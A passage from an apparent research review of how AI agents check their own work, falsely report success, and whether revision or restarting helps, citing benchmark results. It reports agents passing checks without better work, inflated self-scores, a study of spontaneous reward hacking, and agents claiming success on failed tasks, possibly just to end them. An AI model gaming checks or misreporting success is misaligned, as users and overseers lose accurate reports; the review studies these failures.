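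A gate can be inaccurate even when the agent is kept away from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured accuracy by deliberately spoiling work that had passed and resubmitting it. They found 47 defects in the gates of their catalogue of 69 loops, which had already passed review. One gate required a ledger to balance and passed an empty ledger. Another, written to catch invented legal citations, missed some because it only looked for citations in the formats found in its list of real ones.

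After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 spoiled pieces of work. But the researchers had used the same examples to guide the repairs, so they froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates passed 14 of 60 spoiled pieces, or 23.3% (95% interval 14–35%). Three gates accepted legal or privacy documents that had all the required headings but no text beneath them. The researchers had already fixed the same fault in a fourth gate but overlooked it in these three.

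The 23.3% false acceptance rate is for one kind of deliberate damage, and agents may rarely produce empty documents by themselves. But the jump from zero shows that a check's performance on known faults is a poor guide to its false acceptance rate on new ones.

### What outside checks cost and miss

Outside checks can test the wrong thing. One gate in the catalogue measures readability by requiring an average of at most 25 words per sentence. An agent can pass it by splitting long sentences, whether or not the result is easier to read. Test suites have the same weakness, as the incorrect pattern-matching program on MBPP+ showed.

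Retries may also raise a check's false acceptance rate. An agent that revises in response to rejections learns what the check accepts. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the agent to get better at passing without necessarily doing better work, but they haven't measured this effect.

The check may also share the agent's blind spots. Language models increasingly write the tests as well as the work, and a model that omits a case from a program may also omit it from the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite related work in which two copies of one model worked in sequence, and both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Preventing the agent from editing the check doesn't protect against errors that the agent and the check share.

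For much open-ended work, no complete check exists. A program can confirm that a research brief's citations are real and its figures add up, but not that its argument is persuasive. Still, programs can check more than developers tend to assume. Bhardwaj and colleagues had set aside four faults as impossible for a program to detect, but when they tried, all four were detectable. One was a reference to a software version that had never existed, which a program can find by checking a list of releases.

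A model judge can cover some of what the program doesn't, without weakening the program's check, as long as a draft has to pass both. A wrong draft then gets through only if both make a mistake. If the program passes 20% of wrong drafts and the judge passes 30%, together they pass 6% if their errors are independent and at most 20% if they aren't. But requiring both also rejects more correct drafts. If the program rejects 5% of correct drafts and the judge rejects 10%, together they reject between 10% and 15%.

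The agent also can't tell from an outside check's rejection whether to try again or give up. The certificate system and the gated loops both use a fixed budget to decide this. Even with a perfect check, the agent still needs to predict what the next revision will do.

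## How accurately AI agents judge their own finished work

The less reliable an agent's judgment of its own draft is, the more it needs an outside check. In 2026 several research groups measured how reliable these judgments are. They gave agents tasks with a hidden grader, let each agent decide when its work was finished, and compared the agent's verdict with the grader's.

### What terminal agents miss

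*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers ten agents that work through a computer's command line. Every agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times. One task is to complete an unfinished mathematical proof so that a proof checker accepts it.

A benchmark normally grades only the final result, and by then the agent may have repaired or broken its first draft. Luo and colleagues therefore had three language models read the record of each run and mark the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. They replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader on that draft. The models also recorded whether the agent's next checks had shown an error. This produced an official grade and the agent's own verdict for each of 2,498 first drafts.

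The agents checked their first complete draft in 99.5% of runs, although their basic instructions didn't ask them to. They passed 90% of correct drafts but caught only 61% of wrong ones. Because only 32% of first drafts were correct, 52% of the drafts that passed were correct. Their fail verdicts were much more reliable than their passes, since 93% of the drafts that failed were wrong.

These rates put f at about 0.39 and m at about 0.10, so J is about 0.52, well above the 0.30 for the CONFIRMED verdict on Big-Bench Hard. An agent evidently learns more from running a program than from rereading an answer. Fewer than 1% of checks gave no usable result.

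The 61% is probably too high, because the annotating models counted an error as caught if a check's output showed it, even if the agent at first overlooked it. Each model also made mistakes, matching between 77% and 87% of the human-corrected labels on 20 runs.

| Agent | First drafts correct | Wrong drafts caught | J | Passed drafts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 0.62 | 30% |
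| Qwen3.5-122B | 25% | 63% | 0.53 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 0.40 | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 0.47 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 0.41 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 0.48 | 67% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 0.52 | 52% |

The stronger agents caught a smaller share of their own errors, but they are not necessarily worse at checking. A strong agent avoids the mistakes that a simple test would expose, so the ones left in its drafts are harder to find.

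The same thing could happen within a single run. Suppose a check always catches 61 of every 100 wrong drafts and always misses the other 39. If the agent repairs half of the ones it catches, about 70 wrong drafts remain, including the 39 that the check misses. The false acceptance rate rises from 0.39 to about 0.55, though neither the check nor the agent's honesty has changed.

### What a pass is worth

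The belief update from VRR-Stop turns these rates into a probability that the draft is correct, which starts at 0.32 for an average first draft. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.39, or about 2.3, and each fail multiplies them by 0.10/0.61, or about 0.16.

| Result of the agent's checks | Belief that the draft is correct |
|---|---|
| No check yet | 0.32 |
| One fail | 0.07 |
| One pass | 0.52 |
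| Two independent passes | 0.72 |
| Three independent passes | 0.86 |
| Five independent passes | 0.97 |

The inputs are averages over ten agents, and no single agent has exactly these rates. Three independent passes would bring Qwen3.5-9B to only 0.80 and Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.90.

The assumption that checks are independent matters more than the differences between agents. It requires every new check to have the same 61% chance of catching an error, even one that all the earlier checks missed. But the agent that wrote the draft also chooses the tests, so if it misunderstood a requirement, its tests will probably reflect the same misunderstanding. In the extreme case, later checks repeat the first one's mistakes, and any number of passes leaves the belief at 0.52. With the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured, four passes would count for at most about two independent ones and give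 a belief of at most 0.72. Their models were grading text, though, and an agent that can write new tests may do better.

Indirect evidence suggests that later work uncovers some of the errors an agent's first check misses. In Luo and colleagues' study, the agents' accuracy rose from 32% on the first complete draft to 57% at the end of the run. The agents repaired 49% of the errors that their first checks exposed, which explains about 18 points of that 25-point rise. Most of the other 7 points must have come from wrong drafts that passed the first check but that the agent later fixed. Those points amount to roughly a quarter of the wrong drafts that passed, and an agent that stopped at its first pass would have lost them. The researchers didn't measure how often a second check of the same draft would have caught the error.

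### Stopping on a false claim of success

A missed error does lasting harm only if the agent then stops. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked at where agents stopped. The agent receives a research paper, its code and a bare machine, and must get the code running. A hidden test then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments. Five models attempted 51 tasks each and failed in 181 of the 255 runs.

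In 102 of those 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself, and in the rest it reached a time or step limit. Each agent had to write a status report, and in those 102 runs the agents reported success 60 times and partial success 32 times.

The agents also ended 59 successful runs, but reported only partial success in one of them. At most 58 of their 118 declarations of success were therefore right, or 49%. This is close to the 52% for drafts that passed the terminal agents' checks, although the tasks and models were all different. Reports of partial success were far more reliable, since 32 of 33 came from runs that had failed. The work was right in 20 of the 25 runs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended, but in only 3 of the 45 that GPT-5.4-Mini ended.

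In all 32 of the failed runs that the three best models ended themselves, they had first run a real test of the software, so carelessness doesn't explain their failures. Each test was either the wrong one or too weak. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex was setting up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It installed the method's own library, wrote a test around a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. The paper's experiment also needed a second software package, which the agent had never installed and the toy test never used, so repeating the test would not have revealed the problem.

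The instructions were partly at fault because they called for a simple test, such as a small demonstration, and prohibited running the full experiments. An agent told to run the smallest possible version of the paper's experiment might have found the missing package.

Agents run out of time more often on longer tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks, usually with a limit of about 90 minutes. A hidden grader awarded partial credit from 0 to 1, and a run counted as solved at 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs were solved. The researchers sorted 660 of the unsolved runs by cause and found that 518 had run out of time and the agent itself had ended 124. Even if agents also ended all 50 solved runs themselves, at most 29% of the runs they ended were solved (50 of 174).

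Not all of those 124 early exits are false claims of success, since an agent may also stop because it knows it is stuck. Li and colleagues identify 14 in which the agent stopped with the work nearly complete, having scored at least 0.75. Seven different models did this on the same task, scoring between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. The benchmark's visible tests cover only simple cases, while most of the credit depends on harder hidden ones. That the models stopped at such similar points suggests they overlooked similar requirements. If so, asking one to check another's work might not have helped.

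### Finishing without noticing

An agent can also make the opposite error and keep working after it has completed the task. In *DeployBench*, 15 of the 74 successful runs ended at a limit before the agent had decided it was done. If further revisions can damage a correct draft, this error can also turn a success into a failure.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as switching on a lamp. The agent sees only what its camera shows, gets no signal when an action works, and must end by reporting the state of the task. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether its report was right.

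Models with similar skill at the tasks made very different errors. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it never reported success and used up its remaining steps, mostly on walking around. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, almost never had this problem because it reported success so readily, but its reports were false in 70% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 falsely reported success in 54% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25%. Gemini also reached the goal most often, in 58% of tasks, and nearly always reported it correctly.

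For the ten models studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress at all. Chen and colleagues note that the agent may have misread the scene or may have reported success just to end the task. Either would make a stopping rule based on the agent's verdict less reliable.

The researchers then told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked, without telling them whether the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its correct finishes rose by only 0.9 points. It made fewer false reports mainly by running longer, and more of its runs ended with no report. Gemini's correct finishes rose by 13 points, because it could already recognise when it had succeeded. A stricter stopping rule would reduce false reports from a model like Claude Sonnet 4, but it would make a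 model like InternVL even less likely to stop.

### The newest models

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on writing programs that control a simulated two-armed robot. The agent ends each attempt by stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden check of the objects' positions and movements determines whether it did. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 with the researchers' own control program and in 34 with Claude Code.

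| Agent | Failures with a claim of success | Successes without a claim of success | Claims of success that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeployBench*, five models | 60 of 181 (33%) | 16 of 74 (22%) | at most 49% |
| *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 20 (15%) | 1 of 55 (2%) | 95% |
| *CodeActionBench*, Claude Opus 5, researchers' program | 13 of 38 (34%) | 1 of 37 (3%) | 73% |
| *CodeActionBench*, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 11 of 41 (27%) | 4 of 34 (12%) | 73% |

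In *DeployBench*, 16 runs succeeded without the agent claiming success. Fifteen of them ended at a limit, and in the other the agent reported partial success.

In every row, the share of failures that agents claimed as successes was larger than the share of successes they left unclaimed. Likewise, the terminal agents' checks passed 39% of wrong drafts and failed 10% of correct ones. Stopping on wrong work is therefore the more common error for the agents in these three studies. Failing to recognise success is a serious problem mainly in the household tasks, where InternVL3.5-38B ended 66% of all tasks without a report.

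In some failed attempts in *CodeActionBench*, the agent reached a limit before it could make any claim. If attempts without a claim are excluded, Claude Opus 5 has a J of about 0.5 with either control program, similar to the terminal agents, and GPT-6 Astra has a J of about 0.8. But Astra made a claim in only 17 of its failed attempts. Three of those claims were false, which is compatible with a true false-claim rate from 4% to 43%. The two models also ran under different control programs.

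The reliability of a claim also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Astra's claims were right 95% of the time on tasks it mostly completed. If it completed only 20% of a harder set and its error rates stayed the same, about 58% of its claims would be right. *DeployBench* and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* have no results for Astra, so they don't show how well it judges its work on long computing tasks.

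### Does the bias grow with revision?

If an agent's scores for its own work rise faster than the work's quality, any fixed score threshold for stopping will eventually fail. Two studies from 2024 provided the first evidence that scores do outpace quality in practice, but the models they tested are now obsolete.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences, then grade and revise their translations for ten rounds. Grades ran from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. Over two revisions it changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated". The score it gave itself rose from −11 to 0, while a human grader gave −11 both times. Over ten rounds, translations of a sample of Yoruba sentences did not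 measurably improve, but the average gap between GPT-4's score and the human score grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6.

Part of that growth probably came from selection. The loop accepted a revision only if its self-score was higher, so it favoured revisions that happened to be graded too high, as keep-best does. In a second experiment, without any revision, Xu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B write several independent translations and keep the one it graded highest. Its scores were 8.8 points too high when it wrote one translation and 20.9 points too high when it chose from 32.

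*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the revision loop. GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays for five rounds, acting as both author and judge. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human readers' scores fell at the end. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when the author and judge saw different numbers of past rounds. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. So for GPT-3.5, much of the inflation came from the conversation the author and judge shared, and grading in a fresh context removed it.

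In the study of advice for rice farmers, a fresh context didn't remove the bias. The model judges overrated the last draft by more than the first, though they weren't told which round either came from. The bias can therefore grow over the rounds even when the judge has no information about the loop.

### Fresh contexts and separate judges

More recent experiments help to separate the causes of this bias, although most compare judges on fixed outputs and so measure its size rather than its growth across revisions. One cause is a model's belief that the work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges that didn't know whose choices they were scoring showed no preference for their own, once the researchers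 had controlled for differences in quality and in the judges' strictness. Adding an authorship label to identical work shifted the scores again.

Leaving out the author's name and the draft's history should therefore remove this part of the bias with almost no effort. Using a reasoning model is not a substitute, because the two that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested still favoured their own answers, and not necessarily less than ordinary language models did.

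Another cause is that the judge can't tell good work from bad, and hiding the author doesn't help with that. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) includes an experiment with 1,920 programs. A judge picked the best of 16 attempts at each problem, and unit tests then checked whether its choice worked. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, its scores overstated the quality of its choices by 0.59. Using a separate, stronger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the overstatement by about a third, to 0.38.

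Asking the judge to solve the problem before grading also helped, but only if the judge could solve it, and it made the smallest model's scores worse. Changing one word in the instructions made judges from the Llama and Mistral families, which had rejected too many programs, accept far too many. A developer who edits a judge's prompt after measuring its bias has to measure the bias again.

None of this shows how much a fresh context would help a terminal agent. The agent usually bases its verdict on a test it ran, and in the AdaLoRA case the test result was accurate. A new reader would help only by noticing that the test covered the wrong thing.

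### What each position can claim

An agent can reasonably use a score threshold to decide when to stop if its claims of success are as reliable as GPT-6 Astra's were on the robot tasks. If the average terminal agent stops the first time it judges its work to have passed, it will return a wrong draft almost half the time. Raising the threshold can't help when the agent judges its work only as pass or fail.

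Rules that weigh the expected gain from another revision make better use of the same checks, because they account for how likely the draft is to be correct after a pass or a fail. After a fail, that chance is 7%, so a revision is unlikely to break a correct draft. After a pass, it is 52%, and another revision raises the chance that the draft is correct if the repair rate (how often revision fixes a wrong draft) is more than about 1.1 times the damage rate (how often it breaks a correct one). Whether the agent should stop after a pass therefore depends more on those two rates than on the pass itself.

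A J of 0.52 is high enough for repeated checks to work well if they are independent, since five passes would raise the belief that the work is correct to 0.97. The AdaLoRA case shows that some checks are not independent at all. Developers who want to rely on repetition should have the agent write a different test from the requirements each time.

There is least evidence about stopping when improvement ends. The benchmarks that recorded the agents' verdicts didn't record a grade for every draft, and a pass doesn't show which of two passing drafts is better. The translation and rice advice results are both evidence against the assumption that bias stays constant, although in the rice study the judges' scores still peaked close to the right draft.

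These results support outside checks most strongly, because the agents' worst mistake was testing something other than what the user needed. But people who already knew how to solve each task built the hidden graders that exposed this mistake, and a user with a new request has no such grader.

The most informative next experiment would be to recheck the drafts that passed the first check. The replay method of Luo and colleagues makes this practical because it can restore any first draft on a fresh machine. Of every 100 first drafts, about 29 are correct and pass, and about 26 are wrong and pass. Researchers could have the same agent check those 55 again, then the same model with no history, then a different model. If the second check is independent of the first, it will catch about 16 of the 26 wrong drafts, and repetition is enough. If it catches only one or two, the agent needs an outside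 check. Every judge should check the same drafts, as in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which does this with medical answers, so that differences in draft quality don't affect the comparison. Repeating the experiment after every revision would also show whether f rises during a run, in which case a fixed threshold would fail.

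## Whether another revision improves or damages the work

The positions also differ on whether another revision usually improves the work or damages it, and therefore on whether stopping early gives up quality or protects the draft. Results so far are mixed. The terminal agents gained 25 percentage points on average after their first complete solution, and programs on EffiBench improved for three or four rounds, but five revisions in the GSM8K stress test cut the share of correct answers from 70% to 12%.

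### Revising without knowing what is wrong

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays, humanities questions and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 answers these questions for each response, and a response passes only if it satisfies all of them. Experts with PhDs reviewed a sample of the checklist questions and judged 96% appropriate.

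Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it, for up to five turns in all. In one setting it got no feedback. In the other, the researchers told it after each turn which checklist items it had failed.

| Model | Passed at turn 1 | Turn 5, no feedback | Turn 5, told what it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
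| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, the change from first to last turn ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points across the models, and no model passed more than 31.3% of the problems. The last column makes revision look easier than it is, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 75.8% when it received the whole checklist and no other feedback, so it could make most of the necessary changes once it knew the grading criteria. When models received feedback on only half of the items they had failed, they fixed those and left most of the others.

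The models could end their own runs, and on average they did so around turns 3 to 4. Most of their responses still failed at that point, but stopping later would have gained them little. Models that ran longer tended to score lower, but this doesn't show that extra turns do harm, because the weaker open-weight reasoning models ran longest. Results by turn for a single model are more informative. Gemini scored 29.5%, 30.7%, 31.1%, 31.1% and 31.3%, so by turn 3 it had found nearly everything it was going to find alone. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 70% shorter after the first turn, and in one example its third turn only confirmed that the existing solution was consistent.

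A revision of this kind may be no better than a second try. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared revising with answering again on a multiple-choice test of mathematical reasoning, and revising was no more accurate for any of the five models. When the task was to predict a film rating from a review, revising made all five less accurate. Part of that loss came from a prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree with its earlier rating, but some of the loss remained with a neutral prompt.

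The researchers then told the models whether each multiple-choice answer was right or wrong. The models kept 97–99.9% of their correct answers but corrected only 17–41% of the wrong ones. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. Even perfect pass/fail verdicts, with no other feedback, therefore helped the models keep correct answers much more than fix wrong ones.

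### How a wrong draft misleads the next attempt

An agent that revises has its old draft in view, and this can make the next one worse. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models the same problems with and without a wrong solution in the prompt, and told them to check the solution before answering. Accuracy with the wrong solution is a repair rate, while accuracy without it is the success rate of a fresh attempt. These are the results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition:

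| Model | Fresh attempt | With one wrong draft in view |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

On the mathematics problems, most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points. The strongest models lost much less, and sometimes nothing.

To see what the models took from the wrong drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution corresponds to a tree of operations, so the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how similar two solutions are. After reading a wrong solution, models wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote without seeing it. Telling the models that the draft was wrong and warning them not to copy it didn't restore accuracy on most tasks. GPT-OSS-20B solved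 only 34% of the competition problems even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

This effect accumulates over repeated revisions. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own answers. Taking a majority vote over independent answers instead became more accurate with more answers. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for a number but not for a research brief.

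Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to start again whenever it judged a draft wrong. On problems from another competition, the training raised its accuracy when it was shown a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with a fresh attempt. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

### Starting afresh as a third option

An agent that doubts its draft can therefore do something other than stop or revise it. It can discard the draft and write another without looking at the old one. Let a be the chance that such a fresh draft is correct. If b is the agent's belief that its current draft is correct, the chance of ending with a correct draft is

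stop: b  revise: b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r  restart: a.

Suppose a revision fixes a wrong draft with probability r = 0.2 and breaks a correct one with probability d = 0.1, while a restart produces a correct draft with probability a = 0.5. If b is the probability that the current draft is correct, the agent should restart when b is below 0.43, revise when it is between 0.43 and 0.67, and stop when it is above 0.67. Revision is best in the middle range because it preserves most correct drafts. If a is above r/(r + d), revision is never the best choice, provided that r + d is below 1 and that a revision and a restart take the same effort.

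The value of a has to be specific to the task at hand. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so 50% of its first attempts succeed. After a failure, the task is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, and a fresh attempt has only an 18% chance of success. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) describes a learned rule for abandoning coding attempts. The rule beat random restarts, although it could barely rank attempts at the same task. One would expect this result from a rule that detects hard tasks rather than bad attempts, and on a hard task the restart will probably fail too.

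The most direct comparison of the options comes from a study of simulated robots. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) took 252 programs that had failed to lift or stack cubes and gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, five more tries at each task. The simulator reset the scene before each try and checked whether it had succeeded.

| How the model tried again | Tasks solved within five retries |
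|---|---|
| Edit the failed program, with guidance | 21.4% |
| Write a fresh program, no guidance | 68.3% |
| Write a fresh program, with guidance | 85.3% |

The guidance was a set of short instructions chosen to match the failure, such as to lift the object after grasping it. But instructions chosen for a different failure worked just as well (86.1%), so the model seems to have benefited from general advice about the task rather than from a diagnosis of the failure. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, bad advice to grasp objects at the centre reduced success from 97.5% to 82.5%.

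The editing condition changed both the instruction and what the model saw, so the study can't show which caused the poor result. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, wrote fresh programs and solved 52 of 55 previously failed stacking tasks, with or without guidance.

Restarting has no such advantage when most of the earlier work was investigation. A coding agent typically spends more than half of a run reading files and running tests before it first changes the source code. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) returned 223 failed runs to a point just before that change. When the agent continued from there by itself, it solved 9 tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, first read the investigation and wrote a repair plan, the agent solved 79. Restarting from the beginning with the same plan solved 81, so nearly all the improvement came from the plan, but resuming used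 33–41% fewer tokens.

The resumed agents could see their notes and test results but not the failed repair, whereas the models in *Contextual Drag* saw the failed solution. An agent may therefore do best to keep its evidence and discard its draft. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tests a compromise in which a coding agent starts with a clean context but can inspect the abandoned code as an unverified lead. This worked better than a plain restart. Written summaries of the failed run worked less well because they led the new attempt back to the old reasoning.

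Existing agents seldom start over. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that six of nine agents driven by language models only refine a single attempt. In the long machine-learning projects that *TraceML* (2026) analyses, agents almost never went back to an earlier approach, though Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recovered from 89% of the drops in its score.

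### What the instruction asks for

Whether a revision helps also depends on the instruction given. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran four models for 12 turns on 50 problems each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as speed, readability or more detail.

On coding tasks, the stronger models did best on the first turn. Claude Sonnet 4 started as high as 90% correct, but accuracy often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. When the task was generating ideas, asking for novelty raised originality at first but lowered feasibility over time, while asking for practicality made the ideas clearer and more feasible. In mathematics, Claude reached 76% accuracy by the last turn when asked to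 elaborate on each step, but asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%.

These results are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output, not the original task, so a program could easily lose a requirement that the tests depended on. The mathematics results are also hard to believe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from near 7% to 82% on very difficult olympiad problems without receiving the problems again. A Gemini model graded the answers, and it may have scored long ones too highly.

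Specific instructions can also improve one quality at the expense of another. In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of possible faults, such as incomplete coverage, and had it grade and revise its answers against them five times. When the model looked for evidence for a scientific claim, the share it found rose from 74% to 85%. When it picked the sentences of a privacy policy that answered a question, the share of relevant sentences it found rose from 45% to 66%, but the share of its picks that were relevant fell from 68% to 53%. It also became worse at recognising questions that the policy didn't answer. If the model had scored itself on coverage, it would have rated all of these changes as improvements.

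### When continued work pays

The best current models revise well when a program lists their exact errors. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for short texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in 17.4%.

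In 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the type of requirement, the model returned an earlier draft word for word. Runs with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, so a repeated draft is an easily detected sign that the agent should change its approach. In the main comparison, removing the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft made two models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but only 11 and 5 points more likely to succeed in the end.

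The program in this experiment also stopped the loop at the first correct draft so, as with keep-best on EffiBench, no revision could damage finished work. An agent that relies on its own noisy grades would gain less without that protection.

Models can sometimes give themselves reliable feedback if the answer is easy to check. Stav and colleagues report how many answers each model repaired and damaged in one unaided revision. These counts give the repair and damage rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 on four sets of questions. SAT problems require finding values that make a logical formula true, and BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

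| Questions | First answers correct | Repair rate r | Damage rate d | r/(r + d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% | 1.00 |
| BBEH, open answers | 29% | 14% | 24% | 0.37 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | 0.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11% | 12% | 77% | 0.14 |

On the SAT problems, the model could substitute its values into the formula and check whether they satisfied it. On Humanity's Last Exam it had no such check, and it abandoned most of its few correct answers, many of which were probably lucky guesses. Across the BBEH tasks, models gained more from revision where answers were easier to verify.

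Feedback from running the work helps explain the terminal agents' large gain, but feedback that doesn't identify the fault isn't enough. The coding agents in *PAUSE* could run tests, yet they repaired few of their failures without the stronger model's plan.

Revision is also more likely to do harm when more of the first drafts are correct, because there is more correct work to damage. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that revision breaks even when the repair rate is 3 times the damage rate if 75% of first drafts are correct, and 19 times if 95% are. For the terminal agents, with 32% correct, the repair rate only has to be about half the damage rate. A model whose repair and damage rates were the same on every task could therefore improve its work on hard tasks and make it worse on easy ones.

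### The rates that would settle the matter

Most studies report only accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to calculate r and d. In Reitich's example, GPT-4's correct answers on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after one revision. The revision may have damaged 8 correct answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 wrong ones. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each answer before and after the revision.

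The rates also depend on what the model is given. When Reitich gave a revising model extra material written by another model, the number of working programs it broke rose from 28 to 100 out of 357. The rates can also change between rounds. Lee and colleagues' counts for DeepSeek-R1 give a damage rate of about 6% in the first revision and 43% in the second, while the repair rate rose from 3% to 14%.

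Researchers would need to measure r and d for current agents on terminal work and repairs to existing software. They would need separate rates for each round, and for drafts that passed and failed the agent's own check. The rates after a pass matter most, because agents usually stop there and about half of the terminal agents' passing drafts were wrong. To measure a, researchers should also run fresh attempts at the same tasks with the same token budget.

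When first drafts are usually right, researchers need to measure the damage rate most precisely. At 95% correct, a damage rate of 4% cancels a repair rate of 76%. Measuring a 4% rate to within about 2 points takes roughly 500 correct drafts, more than most of these experiments had. The values of r and a matter more when first drafts usually fail, and researchers can estimate both from the many wrong drafts.

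For research briefs and other open-ended work, these rates should be measured separately for each checklist item, since one revision may both add missing evidence and introduce an irrelevant passage. The agent should not see the checklist, and people should check a sample of the grades.

The replay method that Luo and colleagues used on terminal tasks could provide all of these figures. Researchers would restore each first draft several times and have the agent revise it unaided, revise it with test results, or start again from its notes. If *a* exceeded *r*/(*r* + *d*) on a kind of task, agents should stop or restart on such tasks, and revision would be worth using only where it took much less compute than a fresh attempt.
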